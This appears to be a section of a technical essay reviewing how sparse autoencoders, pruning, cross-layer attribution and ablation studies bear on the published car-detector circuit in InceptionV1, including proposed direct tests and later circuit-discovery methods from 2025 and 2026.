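In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that someone might "unfold" a network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to do this. If mixed4d stores cars as a direction across many dog detectors, a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer could recover the direction as a single feature.

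In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton applied the method to five early layers, ending with mixed3b, well before the car circuit. The method can separate a mixed neuron. Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover feature that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton increased the penalty for using many features at once, the leftover feature weakened and the two curve detectors grew stronger, which suggests that the leftover feature was a flaw in the autoencoder.

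Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches of a layer and later found that many features were spread across branches. In mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there. By Szegedy and colleagues' channel counts, 4d:417 is in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d, while 4d:277 and 4d:241 are in the 3×3 branch, so an autoencoder trained on only one branch would miss part of the car signal.

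In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Matthew Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer has neurons, about 8,400 for mixed4d, and could use only 32 of them at any one position. Bozoukov chose the number of features, so it is not evidence that mixed4d has thousands of features.

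Bozoukov traced one circuit through the same three layers as the car circuit. In mixed4b, one feature detects animals facing left and another detects animals facing right. Both feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which feeds three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The other features Bozoukov describes mostly detect animal parts, poses, kinds of dog and colours.

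Neither study reports a car feature in mixed4d. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because Gorton's paper covers the early layers, not mixed4d, and Bozoukov was looking for differences between branches, not trying to list every feature. A convincing candidate would fire on photographs of cars, draw on 4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241, and receive strong positive weights from 4c:447. Finding one would show that the car signal can be separated from the dog signal, but not that the later layers of InceptionV1 separate it.

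## Tests by pruning and ablation

Explaining the car neuron, 4c:447, by its window, car body and wheel inputs leaves out the other 509. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used the car circuit to raise three questions about explanations of this kind: what justifies keeping those three connections, how much of the neuron's behaviour they preserve, and what the window, body and wheel detectors are themselves made of. To answer them, they removed connections from a network and measured how much a neuron's responses changed.

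### Pruning a network down to one neuron

Pruning means removing weights from a trained network. Engineers usually prune to make a network smaller, then retrain what remains to recover lost accuracy. Hamblin and colleagues did not retrain, because they wanted to find circuits that already existed in the network. They removed whole weight maps, which they call kernels, so that they could draw what was left as a diagram and trace it back to the pixels.

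There are far too many combinations of weight maps to try them all, so they gave each map a score and kept the highest-scoring ones. The score that worked best was

$$S = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \left|\, c(p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c(p)} \right|$$

Here $c(p)$ is what the weight map contributes at position $p$, $P$ is the number of positions, and $f$ is the total response of the neuron under study. The derivative measures how much $f$ would change if the contribution changed slightly. A map scores highly if it contributes a lot and the neuron is sensitive to that contribution. Hamblin and colleagues added up the scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class. They then ran the pruned network on the same photographs and correlated the neuron's new responses with its original ones.

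They did this for 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of four networks: AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. Pruning by gradient-based scores preserved the responses better than pruning by weight size. That matters for the car circuit, whose three part detectors have the largest weights to 4c:447. But weight size is probably a better guide in the car circuit than it was in this comparison, because the three published weight maps show direct connections to the car neuron. The comparison covered every earlier layer, where a large weight may lead to a neuron that hardly affects the target.

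In AlexNet, a neuron called conv3:56 originally depended on 12,864 weight maps. Hamblin and colleagues kept only 13, and the neuron's responses remained highly correlated with the original ones. The strongest path in the diagram detects a magenta dot in the middle right of the neuron's receptive field, although the neuron's feature visualization suggests something much more complicated. Few neurons are likely to be this simple. In a version of AlexNet trained to have many near-zero weights, keeping half the maps gave a correlation above 0.99 for all 896 neurons tested. When 20 percent or fewer were kept, the correlations varied widely.

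Hamblin and colleagues did not report a result for the car neuron. All the neurons they examined individually are in AlexNet, and for Inception they gave only the median over the 60 random neurons.

Someone could run the same test on 4c:447. The test would keep 72 of the 12,288 weights into the 24-channel bottleneck (three part detectors times 24 channels) and all 24 of the five-by-five grids that follow. The ReLU between the two steps would stay in place, so the test would not depend on the approximation in the published weight maps.

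A high correlation would still not show that the neuron is pure. Suppose 4c:447 gave 10 for each of 20 car photographs, 1 for each of 100 dog photographs and 0 for the other 1,880. A pruned circuit that kept the car responses and lost all the dog responses would have a correlation of 0.98 with the original.

### Splitting a polysemantic neuron

Pruning can also test whether a neuron that seems to detect two different things really does. Another AlexNet neuron, conv5:9, responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If it were responding to some hidden similarity between them, both responses would depend on the same connections.

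Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to cylinders. As pruning increased, each subcircuit lost the other response before the one it was pruned to preserve. The two subcircuits shared most of the first layer and diverged after it. As a control, the researchers mixed the terrier and cylinder pictures, split them at random and pruned the network to preserve the response to each half. The resulting subcircuits were nearly the same. The circuit for a neuron that responds to monkeys' faces and written text also split into two subcircuits.

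The dog detectors in mixed4d would be good candidates for this method. Pruning 4d:417 to preserve only its response to cars would show whether that response depends on 4c:447 or comes through other units, such as the wheel detectors in mixed4c.

### Cross-layer attribution

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, returned to the car circuit in InceptionV1 itself. Rajaram and colleagues had first presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Their method, cross-layer attribution, searches for groups of neurons in consecutive layers that strongly affect one another on a chosen set of images. For an earlier neuron $m$ and a later neuron $n$, the score on one image is

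$$\text{score}(m,n) = |a_m| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

where $a_m$ is the activity of the earlier neuron and $\lVert a_n \rVert$ is the overall size of the later neuron's response. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, and average it over the images.
2. In the first layer, choose the $k$ neurons with the highest total scores to the whole next layer.
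3. In each later layer, choose the $k$ neurons with the highest total scores from the neurons already chosen in the layer before.
4. Go back and forth through the layers, choosing again in each one according to the scores with the chosen neurons next to it, until the selection stops changing.

The score avoids two weaknesses of reading weights. A neuron that barely fires gets a low score even if its weight is large, and the gradient passes only through bottleneck channels that are active on the image. But the score only estimates what removing a neuron would do. In the invented car example with a bias of −4, the upright car gives an output of 1. Windows and wheels each score 2 and the body scores 1, but removing any one of the three has the same effect, reducing the output to 0. The method also tends to leave out inhibitory neurons, because their gradients are negative.

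Rajaram and colleagues used 100 photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and set $k$ to 5 in mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The resulting 15 neurons included 4c:447 and the three part detectors in mixed4b. Rajaram and colleagues describe the other 11 as selective for car features.

Five neurons picked at random from the 512 in mixed4b would include all three part detectors about once in 2.2 million tries, so the match isn't due to chance. But it is stronger evidence for the part detectors' labels than for their connections to 4c:447. Any method that looks for active, influential neurons on photographs of cars is likely to find wheel and window detectors. The part detectors also needed only a high total score across the five chosen neurons in mixed4c, which they could have reached while contributing little to 4c:447.

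### Replacing car activity with banana activity

Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network's activity to see what changes. Rajaram and colleagues ran photographs of sports cars through InceptionV1 and replaced the activity along every path in their circuit with activity from a photograph of a banana. They measured the effect on the network's output with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of label probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

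Replacing the activations in their circuit with those from a banana image changed the output more than doing the same to a circuit chosen by weight size, by effect on the car labels, or at random. A banana should barely activate car detectors, so the replacement mostly removes the car signal. It may also add some activity caused by the banana, and KL divergence does not separate the two effects.

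The experiment is good evidence that InceptionV1 uses these 15 neurons to recognise sports cars. The claim about the published circuit is narrower, that windows, bodies and wheels drive 4c:447. Testing it would require measuring 4c:447, but Rajaram and colleagues measured only the final output. They also ablated all 15 neurons together, so most of the effect could have come from the 11 that are not in the published circuit. The smaller effect of the weight-based circuit is not evidence against the published four neurons either, because all four are in the circuit that had the largest effect.

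A second experiment seems to be stronger evidence against reading circuits from weights. Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset called CatFish, in which each image places two ImageNet pictures side by side on a plain background. They retrained InceptionV1 to name the pair, such as "sportscar-loafer", and then looked for the neurons responsible for each individual concept. To ablate a concept, they set the concept's neurons in one layer to zero and let this change affect only the concept's neurons in the next layer.

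Removing neurons chosen by weight size had a negligible effect on accuracy, about the same as removing random ones. Removing the most active neurons lowered accuracy, and removing those chosen by cross-layer attribution lowered it much more. Ablating the sports-car neurons specifically impaired recognition of sports cars. When shown a sports car and a loafer, the ablated network was about equally likely to choose any of the pairs that included a loafer.

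This does not test the car circuit either. The retraining had changed the network's weights, and the ablated neurons were in its last three layers, while the car circuit is in the middle. The weight-based method may also have been a poor approximation of what Olah and colleagues did. Rajaram and colleagues describe it as taking the neurons with the largest weights in each layer. Weights are the same whatever the image shows, so nobody can use them to find the neurons for a concept without first identifying a neuron for it. Olah and colleagues started from a neuron they had already identified as a car detector.

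A direct test would be to replace the activity of the window, body and wheel detectors one at a time on car photographs and record how far the activation of 4c:447 falls. Replacing the other 509 inputs instead would show how much activation the three detectors can produce alone.

In their original essay, Olah and colleagues also suggested testing whether someone who understands a circuit can predict what happens when its weights change. They planned to try this on their dog-head circuit. The same test could be applied to the car neuron by turning its 24 five-by-five grids of weights upside down. The part detectors would still respond to upright wheels and windows, so the edited neuron should respond more strongly to a collage with wheels above windows than to a normal car.

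### Car-selective neurons in mixed4d

Rajaram and colleagues call five neurons in mixed4d car-selective, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the layer has no pure car detector.

Rajaram and colleagues don't say whether the five include 4d:417, 4d:277 or 4d:241, the dog detectors to which Olah and colleagues connected the car neuron. Rajaram and colleagues' list of neurons that match the published circuit ends at 4c:447, but they count only the first four neurons as the published circuit, so an overlap in mixed4d is still possible.

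If one of the three dog detectors is among the five, the two teams disagree about what it mainly detects. If none is, mixed4d has both neurons that respond mostly to cars and dog detectors that receive some of the car signal. That would weaken the idea that the network spreads the car signal over dog detectors to save neurons, because it would be using several neurons for cars anyway.

The claim that no *pure* car detector exists could still be true in both cases. Rajaram and colleagues illustrate each neuron only with its top photographs, which can't rule out weaker responses to dogs. Their method keeps only five neurons per layer, and some of the five may detect a part, such as a wheel, rather than whole cars. Because it keeps so few, the method would also miss most of a signal spread thinly over dozens of dog detectors.

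Much of this could be settled by measuring how strongly each of the five neurons responds to many photographs without cars, especially photographs of dogs, and how much the probability of "sports car" falls when only the signal from 4c:447 to the three dog detectors is removed. A clear fall would mean that later layers use the car signal in the dog detectors.

### Circuit discovery in 2025 and 2026

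Later researchers have improved the methods but applied them to other networks, and have not retested the car circuit. Some of the improvements address weaknesses in the evidence for the circuit.

The circuit may depend on which photographs the researchers used. Rajaram's poster on the project lists the need for a well-defined set of images as a limitation. Rajaram and colleagues found that their circuits changed little as they increased the number of neurons per layer, but they did not report what happened with different photographs.

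Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this problem. For image classifiers, they delete each photograph with probability 0.6, run a circuit-discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only neurons that the method selects reliably, with a threshold of 95 percent. For a deletion probability $q$ and a threshold $\tau$, the number of changes to the image set that cannot alter the decision about such a neuron is

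$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log q} \right\rfloor$$

With these settings $r$ is 1, so adding, removing or swapping any one photograph makes no difference. The guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

In the network ResNet-101, the certified circuits classified 95 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly with everything else set to zero, compared with 83 percent for ordinary circuits and 78 percent for the full network. They used about a third of the neurons, while ordinary circuits used 70 percent. The circuits' accuracy figures are inflated because each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so one biased towards that label would score well. Applied to InceptionV1, the method could show which of the 11 additional car neurons depend on the choice of photographs, but not that the stable ones detect only cars.

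Żukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, make the replacement image by cutting the object out of a photograph and filling the gap with plausible background. For a car, this would leave the road and buildings in place, which is a more precise comparison than an image of a banana. They also select connections between components, whereas earlier vision methods mostly select neurons. The published car circuit is a claim about connections, but their experiments are on vision transformers, a different type of network from InceptionV1.

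Scores for comparing circuits can also be unreliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same discovery method on tasks with text prompts. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL divergence did worse on new examples. Those scores measured how well a circuit reproduces the full network's output, while Rajaram and colleagues measured the damage from removing a circuit, so the error rates don't apply directly to their results. They are still a reason not to rank car circuits by KL divergence alone.

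If the car signal in mixed4d is spread over neurons that also respond to other things, selecting whole neurons may be the wrong approach, since removing a dog detector that carries part of the car signal also removes its dog signal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) built circuits both from neurons and from features found by sparse autoencoders. The feature circuits did better on all the paper's measures, including how well they accounted for the model's behaviour.

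Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, also built circuits from neurons, but looked for many small circuits in a single image. They found 17 in a photograph of a scoreboard, for things such as flags, a clock and the sky. To test whether two neurons are connected, they silence the first and measure how much the second's activation falls. To exclude links between unrelated concepts, they also require the two neurons to share enough of the photographs that activate them most strongly. The car neuron 4c:447 and the dog detector 4d:417 would probably share almost none, so this rule would discard their connection even if silencing the car neuron had a large effect on the dog detector.
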